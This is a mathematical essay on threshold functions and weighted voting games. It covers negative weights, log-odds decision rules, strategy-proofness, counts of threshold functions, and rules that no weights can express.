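Dropping can also produce a rule that passes everything. Under −2x_A + x_B − x_C ≥ 0, one of Lin and Chen's gates, a proposal with no supporters passes. After dropping, every proposal passes, because any coalition can leave out all its members. Flipping the same function gives [3; 2, 1, 1], an ordinary voting game.

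*Adaptivity is exponentially powerful for testing monotonicity of halfspaces* (Chen, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) also replaces negative weights with zero, but it keeps the threshold of the −1/+1 coding, which raises the 0/1 quota by half the total size of the negative weights. In the three-voter example, the quota rises from 1 to 1.5, which gives the same game as [2; 1, 1, 0], where a winning coalition needs both voter 1 and voter 2.

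Chen and colleagues prove that their version gives a monotone rule as close as possible to the original, meaning that it disagrees on the fewest vote patterns. To see why, fix the votes of the voters with non-negative weights and let the others toss coins. Let a be the fraction of coin-toss patterns for which the proposal passes. Under the original rule, an extra yes among the coin-tossers can only hurt, and under a monotone rule it can only help. By a standard inequality due to Harris, the two outcomes then cannot be positively correlated. So a monotone rule that passes the proposal on a fraction b of the patterns disagrees with the original on at least

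a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

of them. This expression is linear in b, so it is smallest when b is 0 or 1. The best a monotone rule can do is ignore the coin-tossers and choose whichever outcome the original rule gives more often. In the −1/+1 coding, the coin-tossers' weighted votes are distributed symmetrically around zero, so leaving them out and keeping the threshold gives exactly that outcome.

When the two outcomes are equally common, the two choices are equally good, and the representation determines which one results. The rule s₁ + s₂ − s₃ ≥ 1 stays the same if the threshold is 0 instead of 1, because the possible sums are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Dropping voter 3 gives "both" with threshold 1 and "either" with threshold 0. Each differs from the original on two of the eight vote patterns, and no monotone rule does better.

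When more voters have negative weights, dropping those weights can change more outcomes in one coding than in the other. The rule x₁ − x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1 passes a proposal only when voter 1 is the sole supporter. Dropping the negative weights in the 0/1 coding makes voter 1 a dictator and changes three of the eight outcomes. Dropping them in the −1/+1 coding gives a rule that never passes anything and changes only one outcome.

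This distance is useful when the weights are unknown. Suppose someone can submit vote patterns to a hidden threshold rule and see the outcomes, and wants to know whether the rule is monotone or differs from every monotone rule on a fixed share of patterns. If they must choose all the patterns in advance, the number needed grows almost as fast as the square root of n. Chen and colleagues show that choosing each pattern after seeing the previous outcomes reduces the number to a power of log n. Their method classifies a rule as not monotone only after finding two patterns like {1} and {1, 3}, where one more supporter turns a win into a loss.

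### What survives each removal

The table takes dropping in its 0/1 form, with the quota kept. The numbers in brackets are for the three-voter example.

| | Flipping | Dropping |
|---|---|---|
| Resulting game in the example | [2; 1, 1, 1] | [1; 1, 1, 0] |
| Outcome for a given set of yes votes | the same only if the flipped voters' ballots are reversed too | wins stay wins, but some losses become wins |
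| Number of winning coalitions | the same (4 of 8) | the same or larger (6 of 8) |
| Sizes of the weights | the same | negative weights become 0 |
| Quota in the 0/1 coding | rises by the total size of the negative weights (1 to 2) | the same (1) |
| Threshold in the −1/+1 coding | the same (1) | falls by the total size of the negative weights (1 to 0) |
| Null voters | the same voters | dropped voters become null, and others may too |
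| How often a voter is pivotal when the others toss coins | the same | can change (from 1/2 to 0 for voter 3) |
| Result when two voters always vote alike | can change | can change |
| Recovering the original rule | possible from the list of flipped voters | not possible in general |

The two games in the top row disagree about coalitions {1} and {2}, which lose under majority rule and win under [1; 1, 1, 0]. Coalitions {1, 3} and {2, 3} win under both games but lose under the original rule. Reversing voter 3's ballot removes every disagreement between majority rule and the original. The original cannot be recovered from [1; 1, 1, 0] alone, because all five threshold functions with the minimal winning coalitions {1} and {2} reduce to that game.

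When votes are random and coded as −1/+1, flipping a voter changes the sign of the correlation between that voter's vote and the outcome, as noted in a proof in *A Two-regime Khintchine Inequality and an Improved Bound* (2026). The average outcome and the size of every correlation stay the same.

Flipping can change what happens when voters form a bloc. If voters 1 and 3 always vote alike in x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1, their weights cancel and voter 2 decides everything. Under [2; 1, 1, 1], the same bloc has two of the three votes and voter 2 is null. Banakh and Michno need to merge inputs in this way. They consider flipping all the decreasing inputs but reject the idea for their purposes, because the result no longer distinguishes inputs that were originally increasing from those that became increasing by flipping. Instead, they give the two groups separate probabilities of voting yes.

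*On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games* calls threshold functions "equivalent to weighted voting games if we allow negative weights". As a statement about which rules exist, this is false if "weighted voting games" keeps its usual meaning, since x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1 is a threshold function but not a voting game. If the phrase extends the definition to negative weights, the statement is true by definition, but it then covers rules that are not simple games. In their dictionary, Freixas and colleagues give "non-monotonic (simple) game" as the counterpart of an arbitrary Boolean function.

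Flipping shows that every non-constant threshold function is a weighted voting game together with a list of voters whose ballots count in reverse. The paper uses the equivalence in this sense. Its main proof needs two voters who each have a weight of minus half the others' total, with a threshold of zero in the −1/+1 coding. The proof then replaces both weights with their absolute values and calculates how the voters' power indices change. The flipping lemma allows the threshold to stay at zero.

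Dropping negative weights does not give an equivalence, because it maps different functions to the same game. In the example, it treats voter 3 as powerless, although voter 3 decides the outcome whenever voters 1 and 2 disagree.

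## When a decision rule has reason to weight a voter negatively

A rule can have reason to count a voter's support against a proposal when votes are judgements about a question that has a correct answer and the voter is wrong more often than right. An adviser who is wrong 70% of the time on yes/no questions is as useful as one who is right 70% of the time, provided that the listener does the opposite of what the adviser recommends. In an election, a negative weight would be a design error.

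### Weights from Bayes' rule

Suppose that yes and no are equally likely to be the correct answer, and that voter i is right with probability pᵢ, whichever answer is correct and independently of the other voters. Code the votes s₁, …, sₙ as +1 for yes and −1 for no. By Bayes' rule, a yes vote from i multiplies the odds that yes is correct by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and a no vote divides them by the same number. Because the voters are independent, these factors multiply. The odds start at 1, and the rule most likely to be right says yes when they end above 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the rule is

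w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ > 0, where wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

This rule is a threshold function. A voter's weight is positive if pᵢ is above one half, zero if it is exactly one half and negative if it is below. Replacing pᵢ by 1 − pᵢ changes only the sign of the weight. If one answer is more likely than the other from the start, the rule adds the logarithm of the starting odds to the sum, which changes the threshold but not the weights.

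The formula appears in Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) and Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). Shapley had proved it independently, then learned that the same theorem was already known in pattern recognition and automata theory. Shapley and Grofman's example is a group with accuracies 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either of the best two members alone is right 90% of the time, and simple majority is right 87.7% of the time. With log-odds weights, the best two members decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't. This rule is right 92.7% of the time.

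With accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the weights (in natural logarithms) are 1.39, 0.41 and −0.85. The absolute values of the other two weights add up to 1.25, less than 1.39, so voter 1 always decides the outcome. Voter 3 is a null voter despite the negative weight.

With accuracies of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.3, the weights are 1.10, 0.62 and −0.85. Any two of them now outweigh the third in absolute value, so the best rule is s₁ + s₂ − s₃ > 0. This is the rule x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1 from the previous section, and it is right 78.5% of the time. No monotone rule is right more than 75% of the time. Once the votes of voters 1 and 2 are fixed, a monotone rule can either ignore voter 3 or follow voter 3. Following is never better than ignoring, because a yes from voter 3 makes yes less likely to be correct. So the best monotone rule needs only voters 1 and 2, and the best rule for those two is to follow voter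 1.

A voter who is usually right should sometimes get a negative weight. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) let a voter's accuracy depend on the correct answer. If the voter is right with probability α when the answer is yes and β when it is no, the weight is negative when α + β < 1. Suppose yes is correct 90% of the time, and a voter says yes in 90% of the cases where yes is correct and 95% of the cases where no is correct. This voter is right 81.5% of the time, but a yes from them is weak evidence for no.

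### Estimating the weights

In practice someone has to estimate the accuracies. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) proposes weighting participants by their performance in an assessment and limiting each person's influence. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) studies panels of AI models that judge which of two answers is better, and estimates their weights from questions with known answers. Li proves a bound on the panel's error in which each independent judge with accuracy p contributes a factor of 2√(p(1 − p)). A judge who is right 30% of the time therefore lowers the bound by about 8%, the same as one who is right 70% of the time.

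Li then compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with the few most accurate ones on four benchmarks. After a correction fitted to the known answers, the full panel gave better probability estimates than the top three or top five judges on all four. Without that correction, the top five picked the better answer more often than the full panel, with 79.3% against 73.9% on one benchmark. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of negative weights. Li still advises removing judges who are reliably below chance, although the theorem implies that such judges are useful.

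Caution about negative weights is easier to justify for judges whose accuracy is near one half. A judge who is right 55% of the time has about a one in four chance of getting fewer than half of 20 test questions right, and so of receiving a negative weight by mistake. The only comparison in which Li's full panel did not do better involved two judges with accuracies of 41% and 45%, whose votes carry very little information.

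### Voters who are not independent

Dependence between voters can make majority rule more or less accurate. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), a review, credits Ladha (1992) with showing that majority rule can become more accurate when voters tend to make different mistakes. In Shapley and Grofman's main example, which is more extreme, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which. Each of the others is right with probability r, so a unanimous group is always wrong. If r = 0.8, simple majority is right 64% of the time, while a rule that follows a 2–1 majority but opposes a 3–0 vote is right 68% of the time.

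Negative weights cannot produce that rule. A yes from voter 1 passes the proposal if the other two voters disagree and defeats it if both vote yes, so the rule is not unate and cannot be a threshold function. Shapley and Grofman also put nine voters into three such districts and find that, for some values of r, a majority of district majorities is right more often than any weighted vote. When r = 0.9, it is right 90.5% of the time, compared with 88.6% for simple majority.

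In a model by Balasubramanian and colleagues, each pair of voters has some extra tendency to vote alike or to differ. If these tendencies are the same whichever answer is correct, they cancel out of the odds and the best rule is still a weighted vote. Otherwise the best rule also includes products of pairs of votes. They tested both rules with six AI judges on three tasks. The weighted vote that allows for dependence was right 88%, 77% and 64% of the time, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for weights that assume independence and 90%, 79% and 68% for the rule with products.

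Dependence between voters can also make the best weight of a competent voter negative. In one of their numerical examples, a judge who is right about 68% of the time has weight −2.13, but that judge is a null voter, so the sign has no effect. The next example has no null voters. Yes and no are again equally likely to be correct, and the probabilities are the same whichever is correct.

| Who is right | Probability |
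|---|---|
| all three voters | 60% |
| only 1 and 2 | 10% |
| only 1 | 10% |
| only 2 | 10% |
| only 1 and 3 | 5% |
| only 2 and 3 | 5% |

Voters 1 and 2 are each right 85% of the time, and voter 3 is right 70% of the time. When voters 1 and 2 agree, they are always right. When they disagree, voter 3 is right only one time in three, so the best rule goes against voter 3. This again gives the rule s₁ + s₂ − s₃ > 0, which is right 90% of the time. A monotone rule cannot pass a proposal that only voter 1 supports and reject one that voters 1 and 3 support. It must give the less likely answer in at least one of these cases, which lowers its accuracy by at least 2.5 percentage points. The same argument with voter 2 in place of voter 1 lowers it by at least another 2.5 points, so no monotone rule can exceed 85%, the accuracy of voter 1 alone.

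The same effect occurs when forecasters average numerical predictions. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, find that negative weights arise when forecasts are highly correlated and have similar variances. With two forecasts, the noisier one gets a negative weight once the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller error size to the larger, a condition that *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) restates. Subtracting a little of the noisier forecast cancels some of the error that the two share. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. Radchenko and colleagues show that this is not optimal in theory, but they also find that the estimated weights have large variances in the situations that produce negative weights.

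Kirsch and Toth (2021), in *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit*, find that a state's best weight can be negative in a council where each member state casts one weighted vote. The best weights are those that bring the council's margin closest, on average, to the margin in a popular vote. In their model, a nationwide current of opinion of strength g pushes every state in the same direction, and each state also has a local current that is either weak (below g) or strong (above g). The best weight for a very small state is negative if the strong local current is more than three times g.

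A tiny state adds almost nothing to the popular margin, so its vote is useful only as a clue to the nationwide current. Suppose the nationwide current g is 0.2 and the strong local current is 0.7. A large state that votes yes against the nationwide current must have a strong local current, so its margin is 50 points, while one that votes yes with the nationwide current has an average margin of 43 points. A yes from the tiny state suggests that the nationwide current favours yes, so the council should expect slimmer margins from the large states that voted yes.

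### Why interested voters would misreport

Kirsch and Toth call negative weights "rather absurd" in public voting, because a state with such a weight would have a reason to vote against its real preference. The argument applies to every rule that isn't monotone.

Suppose each voter wants the proposal either to pass or to fail, and a truthful voter votes accordingly. A rule is *strategy-proof* if voting untruthfully never gets a voter the outcome they want when voting truthfully would not.

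*Theorem.* A rule with two outcomes is strategy-proof if and only if it is monotone.

If the rule is monotone, a supporter can never turn a failure into a pass by voting no, and an opponent can never turn a pass into a failure by voting yes, so nobody gains by misreporting. If the rule is not monotone, some coalition S wins but loses when one more voter i joins it. Suppose the members of S vote yes, everyone else apart from i votes no, and i wants the proposal to pass. The proposal fails if i votes yes and passes if i votes no, so i gains by misreporting.

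Among non-constant threshold functions, only the weighted voting games are strategy-proof, because a non-null voter with a negative weight should always vote the opposite of what they want.

The theorem has several forms in social choice theory. *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (2022) cites Larsson and Svensson's version, in which the strategy-proof rules that can produce both outcomes are exactly "voting by committees", and notes that a committee is what game theorists call a simple game. *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition* (2024) calls the same rules extended majority voting rules. *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* (2024) presents Moulin's theorem, under which the rules that also treat the two outcomes alike are the strong simple games, where either a coalition or its complement wins, but never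 both.

The result extends to a group that can choose any subset of a list of candidates. If each voter's opinion of a candidate doesn't depend on who else is chosen, the strategy-proof rules that can produce every subset are those that give each candidate a separate monotone rule. Barberà and colleagues proved this in 1991, and *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) restates their theorem.

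Misreporting can undo the gain from a negative weight. Suppose the voters have accuracies 0.75, 0.65 and 0.3, and voter 3 wants the group to adopt their judgement. Voter 3 then reports the opposite, and the negative weight reverses the report. The group ends up with simple majority over the three original judgements, which is right 61.5% of the time instead of 78.5%, and less often than voter 1 alone, who is right 75% of the time.

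### Signals and shared aims

The strategic argument assumes that voters care which outcome wins and know the sign of their weight, so it does not apply when the inputs are sensor readings or medical test results. Kirsch and Toth accept negative weights for estimating a margin and, at a referee's suggestion, for automated systems that can rely on sincere votes.

The reason for a negative weight is less obvious when all voters want the correct answer. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) assumes that voters share this aim and know how accurate they are. A voter who expects to be right 30% of the time would then vote the other way and be right 70% of the time, so nobody needs a negative weight. A negative log-odds weight is therefore useful only if the person who sets the weights knows that a voter is usually wrong and the voter doesn't. If both correct for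 the same errors, the corrections cancel, and the accuracy in the example falls to 61.5% again.

Negative weights that come from dependence give voters less reason to misreport. In the example with the table, voter 3 is right 70% of the time and so has no reason to distrust that judgement. If voter 3 wants the correct answer and knows the rule, reporting sincerely is best. Any other way of voting would be equivalent to applying a different rule to the same three judgements, and no rule can beat this one's 90% accuracy.

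### Abstention

So far, each voter has had two options. If voters can also abstain, there are 3ⁿ possible vote patterns instead of 2ⁿ, and the rule is no longer a Boolean function. The 0/1 and ±1 codings of a vote are also no longer equivalent. Under [3; 2, 1, 1], suppose A votes yes while B and C abstain. The supporters' total is 2, below the quota of 3, so the proposal fails. Strnad codes an abstention as 0, halfway between −1 and +1. The margin is then 2, which meets the corresponding threshold of 2, so the proposal passes.

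Felsenthal and Machover studied such rules in the 1990s under the name "ternary voting games". Freixas and Zwicker (2003) generalised them to any number of ordered levels of approval, with a separate weight for each level. One weight per voter may be too few for the UN Security Council, where in practice a permanent member blocks a resolution by voting no but not by abstaining. The earlier representation, with quota 39, works for this rule if a permanent member gets 7 for a yes, 6 for an abstention and 0 for a no, while each other member gets 1 for a yes and 0 otherwise. Nine yes votes are then enough if no permanent member votes no, even if all five abstain.

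Strnad shows that independent voters who know their accuracies can also reproduce the optimal log-odds weights by abstaining with some of their votes. If two voters with accuracies 0.75 and 0.65 hold 100 votes each, the first casts all of them and the second casts 56. This method cannot produce a negative weight because a voter cannot cast fewer than zero votes.

When voters can abstain, a vote can hurt the side it was cast for, even in a rule without negative weights. Suppose a proposal needs a majority of the votes cast and at least 50 people must vote. With 40 votes in favour and 9 against, it fails because too few people voted. If one more opponent votes no, turnout reaches 50 and the proposal passes.

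## How many threshold functions are weighted voting games

With three voters, 104 of the 256 Boolean functions are threshold functions, and 20 of those are monotone. Both counts include the two constant functions, as published counts of threshold functions usually do. Excluding them from the 20 monotone functions leaves 18 weighted voting games.

### Counting by flips

Let a(k) be the number of monotone threshold functions of k voters in which no voter is null. Then a(0) = 2 (the two constants), a(1) = 1 (the rule that follows the single voter), and a(2) = 2 (AND and OR).

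To build a monotone threshold function of n voters, choose which k of them matter, then choose one of the a(k) rules for those k. So the number with non-negative weights is

M(n) = Σₖ C(n, k) · a(k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n and k runs from 0 to n.

Now take any threshold function and flip every non-null voter whose yes counts against the proposal. The result is monotone, and the same voters matter. Since the function itself fixes which non-null voters to flip, each threshold function corresponds to exactly one monotone threshold function together with one subset of its non-null voters. If k voters matter, there are 2ᵏ such subsets, so the number with weights of any sign is

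T(n) = Σₖ C(n, k) · 2ᵏ · a(k).

For three voters, a(3) = 9. Three of the nine rules treat the voters alike: [3; 1, 1, 1], [2; 1, 1, 1] and [1; 1, 1, 1]. Three more have the form [3; 2, 1, 1], one for each choice of the voter with weight 2. The last three have the form [2; 2, 1, 1], where the voter with weight 2 can win alone and the other two can win together.

| Voters who matter (k) | Ways to choose them | a(k) | Monotone functions | Flips of each | All threshold functions |
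|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 72 |
| Total | | | 20 | | 104 |

With a(4) = 96 and a(5) = 2,690, the same sums give the totals for up to five voters:

| n | Non-negative weights, M(n) | Any weights, T(n) | T(n)/M(n) | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 104 | 5.2 | 8 |
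| 4 | 150 | 1,882 | 12.5 | 16 |
| 5 | 3,287 | 94,572 | 28.8 | 32 |

Alton gave the figure of 14 for two voters in 1962. The ratio T(n)/M(n) can't exceed 2ⁿ, because no function has more than n voters to flip, and it is less than 2ⁿ only because some functions have null voters. We can measure the gap by marking each voter plus or minus and counting the threshold functions that have a representation with weights of those signs, where zero counts as either sign. Each marking gives M(n) functions, since flipping the voters marked minus turns them into the monotone functions. A function with m null voters fits 2ᵐ markings, so 2ⁿM(n)/T(n) is the average of 2ᵐ over all threshold functions. For five voters, this average is 1.11.

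### What people have enumerated

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue, has all three sequences. *Number of N-equivalence classes of threshold functions of exactly n variables* lists a(k) up to k = 8 and gives both formulas. Functions are "N-equivalent" if they differ only by flips. The monotone counts, also up to eight voters, are in *N-equivalence classes of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, and they match the table.

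The list for weights of any sign, OEIS's *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, reaches nine voters, with

T(9) = 144,130,531,453,121,108.

It also gives the identity 2ⁿM(n) = Σₖ C(n, k) · T(k), which follows from the argument about markings. Applied to the ten known values of T, the identity gives M(9) = 281,814,234,754,247. The sum is divisible by 512, as it must be, which is a small check on the published figures. With nine voters, T/M is 511.4, so about one threshold function in 511 is monotone.

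Engineers and game theorists again duplicated much of this work. De Keijzer, Klos and Zhang (2014), in *Finding Optimal Solutions for Voting Game Design Problems*, report that Muroga, Toda and Kondo enumerated the threshold functions of six variables in 1962, that Winder did seven in 1965, and that Muroga, Tsuboi and Baugh did eight in 1970. Krohn and Sudhölter listed the weighted voting games with up to eight players in 1995. They listed only *canonical* games, in which players are numbered from strongest to weakest, so games that differ only in the players' names count once. There are ten canonical games with three players, again including the constants.

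De Keijzer and colleagues credit the nine-player list to Kurz in 2012, but according to OEIS's *Number of NP-equivalence classes of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, Tautenhahn's thesis documented the number first. Kurz also found that the counts for six, seven and eight players in de Keijzer's master's thesis were wrong. De Keijzer and colleagues traced the mistake to a bug and corrected it in their preprint. *Computing characteristic polynomials of hyperplane arrangements with symmetries* (2021) counts threshold functions of up to eight inputs as regions of space.

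In 2014, De Keijzer and colleagues knew of no enumeration of weighted voting games with ten players. The *decisive* ones, in which exactly one of each coalition and its complement wins, have been enumerated. According to OEIS's *Number of NP-equivalence classes of self-dual threshold functions*, there are 52,980,624 decisive weighted games with ten players, up to renaming the players.

That ten-player list contains the same information as the nine-voter total. A threshold function of nine voters, in the −1/+1 coding and with a threshold θ that no sum equals, becomes a ten-voter rule if we add a voter with weight −θ and set the threshold to zero. When the tenth voter says yes, the new rule agrees with the old one. When all ten voters change their votes, the sum changes sign and the outcome reverses. Every ten-voter threshold function with this symmetry comes from exactly one threshold function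 of nine voters, which is why OEIS can describe T(n) as the number of "self-dual" threshold functions of n + 1 variables.

### A bound with a gap in its proof

For general n, de Keijzer and colleagues take two bounds from threshold logic. Žunić's upper bound is T(n) ≤ 2^(n² − n + 1), and Zuev's lower bound, from 1989, is T(n) ≥ 2^(n²(1 − 10/log n)) for large enough n. Since every weighted voting game is a threshold function, the upper bound applies to M(n) too. For the lower bound they argue that T(n) is at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ times M(n), which gives

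M(n) ≥ 2^(n²(1 − 10/log n) − n − 1).

So both classes have about 2^(n²) members, to leading order in the exponent. The upper bound holds only for three or more voters, since for two it allows 8 threshold functions and there are 14. With the natural logarithm, the lower bound's exponent is negative until n is above 22,000, so for smaller n the bound guarantees less than one game.

The proof of the factor 2ⁿ⁺¹ fixes one representation with non-negative weights for each monotone threshold function, then changes the signs of some of the n weights and the quota. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ ways to do this, so each monotone function leads to at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 functions outside the monotone class. The conclusion follows only if every threshold function can be reached from the fixed representations. The proof doesn't show this, and as noted earlier, the result of a sign change in the 0/1 coding depends on the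 representation.

For example, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1 both describe OR. Changing the sign of the first weight gives −x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, which passes a proposal only when voter 2 is the sole supporter, and −x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1, which passes a proposal exactly when voter 2 supports it. OR can also be written as [1; 2, 2] and [1; 2, 1]. Changing signs among the weights and quota of these four representations produces all eight non-monotone threshold functions of two voters, but the proof allows at most 2³ − 1 = 7.

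The bound itself is correct, because counting by flips gives T(n) ≤ 2ⁿM(n), which is tighter by a factor of two. One can also repair the original proof by moving it to the −1/+1 coding, where changing the sign of a weight is a flip and the threshold's sign doesn't need to change. The 2014 journal version keeps the preprint's argument and corrects only a reversed inequality sign.

The preprint adds that a lower bound on the factor between the two classes would tighten the upper bound on the number of games. Counting by flips also gives this lower bound. The factor is close to 2ⁿ, so the upper bound on the number of games drops to about 2^(n² − 2n + 1).

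### Large numbers of voters

Geometry gives much sharper estimates. The n weights and the threshold can be treated as the coordinates of a point in n + 1 dimensions. In the −1/+1 coding, each of the 2ⁿ vote patterns defines a hyperplane, the set of points where its weighted sum equals the threshold. Two points on the same side of every hyperplane give the same function, so the threshold functions correspond to the regions into which the hyperplanes divide the space. Flipping a voter reflects the space and maps the set of hyperplanes onto itself. *Root Cones and the Resonance Arrangement* (2019) notes that Zuev used this symmetry in proving a lower bound.

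Schläfli's bound on the number of regions that hyperplanes through one point can create gives

T(n) ≤ 2 · [C(2ⁿ − 1, 0) + C(2ⁿ − 1, 1) + … + C(2ⁿ − 1, n)].

This bound is exact for one and two voters, but for three it gives 128, while the true count is 104. For large n, the last term is much bigger than the others combined, so the bound is close to 2 · C(2ⁿ − 1, n).

The hard part was to show that T(n) really is that large. Irmatov (2020), in *Singularity of {±1}-matrices and asymptotics of the number of threshold functions*, announced a proof. Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, writes that experts have found unresolved issues in it, and proves the formula by another argument:

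T(n) = 2 · C(2ⁿ − 1, n) · (1 + O(n⁻⁹⁹)).

The O(n⁻⁹⁹) term means the relative error is at most a constant times 1/n⁹⁹. The best earlier lower bound, by Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi, determined the count only to within a factor exponential in n.

The lower bound comes from counting ties. Requiring n chosen vote patterns to tie, meaning that each one's weighted sum equals the threshold exactly, usually fixes the weights and threshold up to scaling. Each such solution is a point. If no other pattern ties at that point, different choices of patterns give different points, and there are at least twice as many regions as points, because reversing all the signs gives a second copy. Xie shows that almost every choice of n patterns has this property. Xie also links to a ChatGPT conversation containing a proof of a weaker version, in which the error tends to zero at an unspecified rate.

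The formula is far off when there are only a few voters. For nine voters it gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, roughly 85 times the true number, because small sets of patterns often force further ties. Kalai, Linial and Odlyzko conjectured how often this happens. If they are right, the formula is within about 3% at fifty voters.

Null voters become extremely rare as n grows, so dividing by 2ⁿ gives the number of weighted voting games:

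M(n) ≈ 2^(1 − n) · C(2ⁿ − 1, n).

Xie measures the size of the larger class, threshold functions, in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of T(n), which is about n² − log₂(n!) + 1. For 100 voters, identifying one threshold function takes about 9,476 bits. Requiring non-negative weights removes 100 of these bits, one for the sign of each voter's weight. The share of threshold functions that are voting games therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows, although nearly all the information in a threshold function is in the sizes of its weights and threshold.

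### Listing every game

The count matters when searching all weighted voting games for the best one, for instance the one whose power indices come closest to a target. De Keijzer and colleagues designed their enumeration for such searches. Trying all whole-number weights is wasteful because, even with the weights limited to 2^(n log n), there are 2^((n+1) n log n) combinations, many more than the roughly 2^(n²) games.

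They represent each canonical game by its minimal winning coalitions instead. They prove that if a canonical weighted voting game has any minimal winning coalitions, one of them can always be removed so that the rest describe another canonical weighted voting game. For example, [3; 2, 1, 1] has the minimal winning coalitions {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Removing {1, 3} leaves [2; 1, 1, 0], and removing {1, 2} from that leaves the rule that passes nothing. (Removing {1, 2} first would leave a game in which voter 3 is stronger than voter 2, so it would not be canonical.)

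An algorithm can therefore start from the rule that passes nothing and add one coalition at a time, using linear programming to check whether weights can still represent the new list. It lists every canonical game in time polynomial in the number of games. Listing them all takes at least one step per game, so a faster method could improve the running time by at most a polynomial factor.

The games are hard to enumerate because there are so many of them. Renaming nine players can produce at most 9! = 362,880 versions of a game, so dividing M(9) by 9! gives a lower bound of 776 million canonical games with nine players. For ten players, de Keijzer and colleagues estimated that their program would need tens of years on an optimistic extrapolation and thousands on a pessimistic one.

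## Monotone rules that no weights can express

Not every monotone rule can be expressed with weights. Of the 168 monotone functions of four voters, 150 are threshold functions. The other 18 cannot be expressed with weights, even if negative weights are allowed.

Freixas and colleagues give one of the 18 as an example. A family is planning its weekend. Ann and Bob are the parents, Claire and Dylan are the children, and a plan goes ahead when at least one parent and at least one child agree. This is a simple game. Suppose it had weights a, b, c and d and a quota q. Ann and Claire win together, and so do Bob and Dylan, so

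a + c ≥ q and b + d ≥ q.

The parents lose without a child, and the children lose without a parent, so

a + b < q and c + d < q.

Adding the inequalities in the first line gives a + b + c + d ≥ 2q, and adding those in the second gives a + b + c + d < 2q, so no such weights exist. Swapping Bob and Claire turns two winning coalitions into two losing ones with the same four people.

Negative weights don't help, because the argument doesn't depend on the signs of the weights. This also follows from the theorem that every monotone threshold function can be written with nonnegative weights.

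### Amending the Canadian constitution

Since 1982, most amendments to the Canadian constitution have needed the approval of at least seven of the ten provinces that together have at least half the population. Freixas and colleagues use an old census to show that no weights can express this rule either. In the table, M stands for Saskatchewan, Manitoba, Nova Scotia and New Brunswick.

| Coalition | Provinces | Population | Outcome |
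|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, British Columbia, Alberta, M | 7 | 62% | wins |
| Ontario, Newfoundland, Prince Edward Island, M | 7 | 55% | wins |
| Quebec, Ontario, M | 6 | 80% | loses |
| British Columbia, Alberta, Newfoundland, Prince Edward Island, M | 8 | 37% | loses |

Both winning coalitions become losing ones when they trade Ontario for British Columbia and Alberta. The first loses after giving up British Columbia and Alberta for Ontario, so those two provinces together would have to weigh more than Ontario. The second loses after the opposite trade, so Ontario would have to weigh more than the two together.

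A one-for-one exchange shows that the family rule is not weighted, while showing this for the Canadian rule takes a one-for-two exchange. In a weighted game, a heavier voter can always replace a lighter one without turning a win into a loss, so any two voters can be ranked. In the family, Claire is the better partner for Ann, but Bob is the better partner for Dylan, so Bob and Claire cannot be ranked. Game theorists call a game *complete* if any two voters can be ranked in this way. Taylor and Zwicker proved that a game is complete exactly when no one-for-one exchange between two winning coalitions makes both lose.

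The Canadian rule is complete. With these census figures, any seven provinces that include Ontario or Quebec have at least half of the population, and the other eight provinces together have only 37%, so the population condition just requires Ontario or Quebec to agree. Those two provinces are interchangeable, as are the other eight, and either of the two is a better partner than any of the eight.

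### Trade robustness

A *trade* takes a list of winning coalitions X₁, …, Xₖ, possibly with repeats, and redistributes their members into k coalitions Y₁, …, Yₖ so that each voter belongs to as many of the Ys as of the Xs. A rule is *trade robust* if no trade produces only losing coalitions.

*Theorem.* A simple game is weighted if and only if it is trade robust.

One direction follows from the calculation for the family, with k coalitions instead of two. In a weighted game, the total weights of the Xs add up to at least kq. If all the Ys lost, their total weights would add up to less than kq. But the two sums are equal, because each voter's weight occurs equally often in both, so at least one Y must win.

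For the other direction, each pair of a winning coalition X and a losing coalition Y gives a vector with 1 for each voter who is only in X, −1 for each voter who is only in Y and 0 for everyone else. A weight vector w represents the rule, with a suitable quota, exactly when its inner product with each of these vectors is positive, because this means that every winning coalition outweighs every losing one. If no such w exists, then by linear programming duality some of these vectors add up to zero when each is counted a suitable positive whole number of times. Listing each pair (X, Y) that many times gives a trade, because each voter's entries sum to zero and so the voter is in equally many Xs and Ys.

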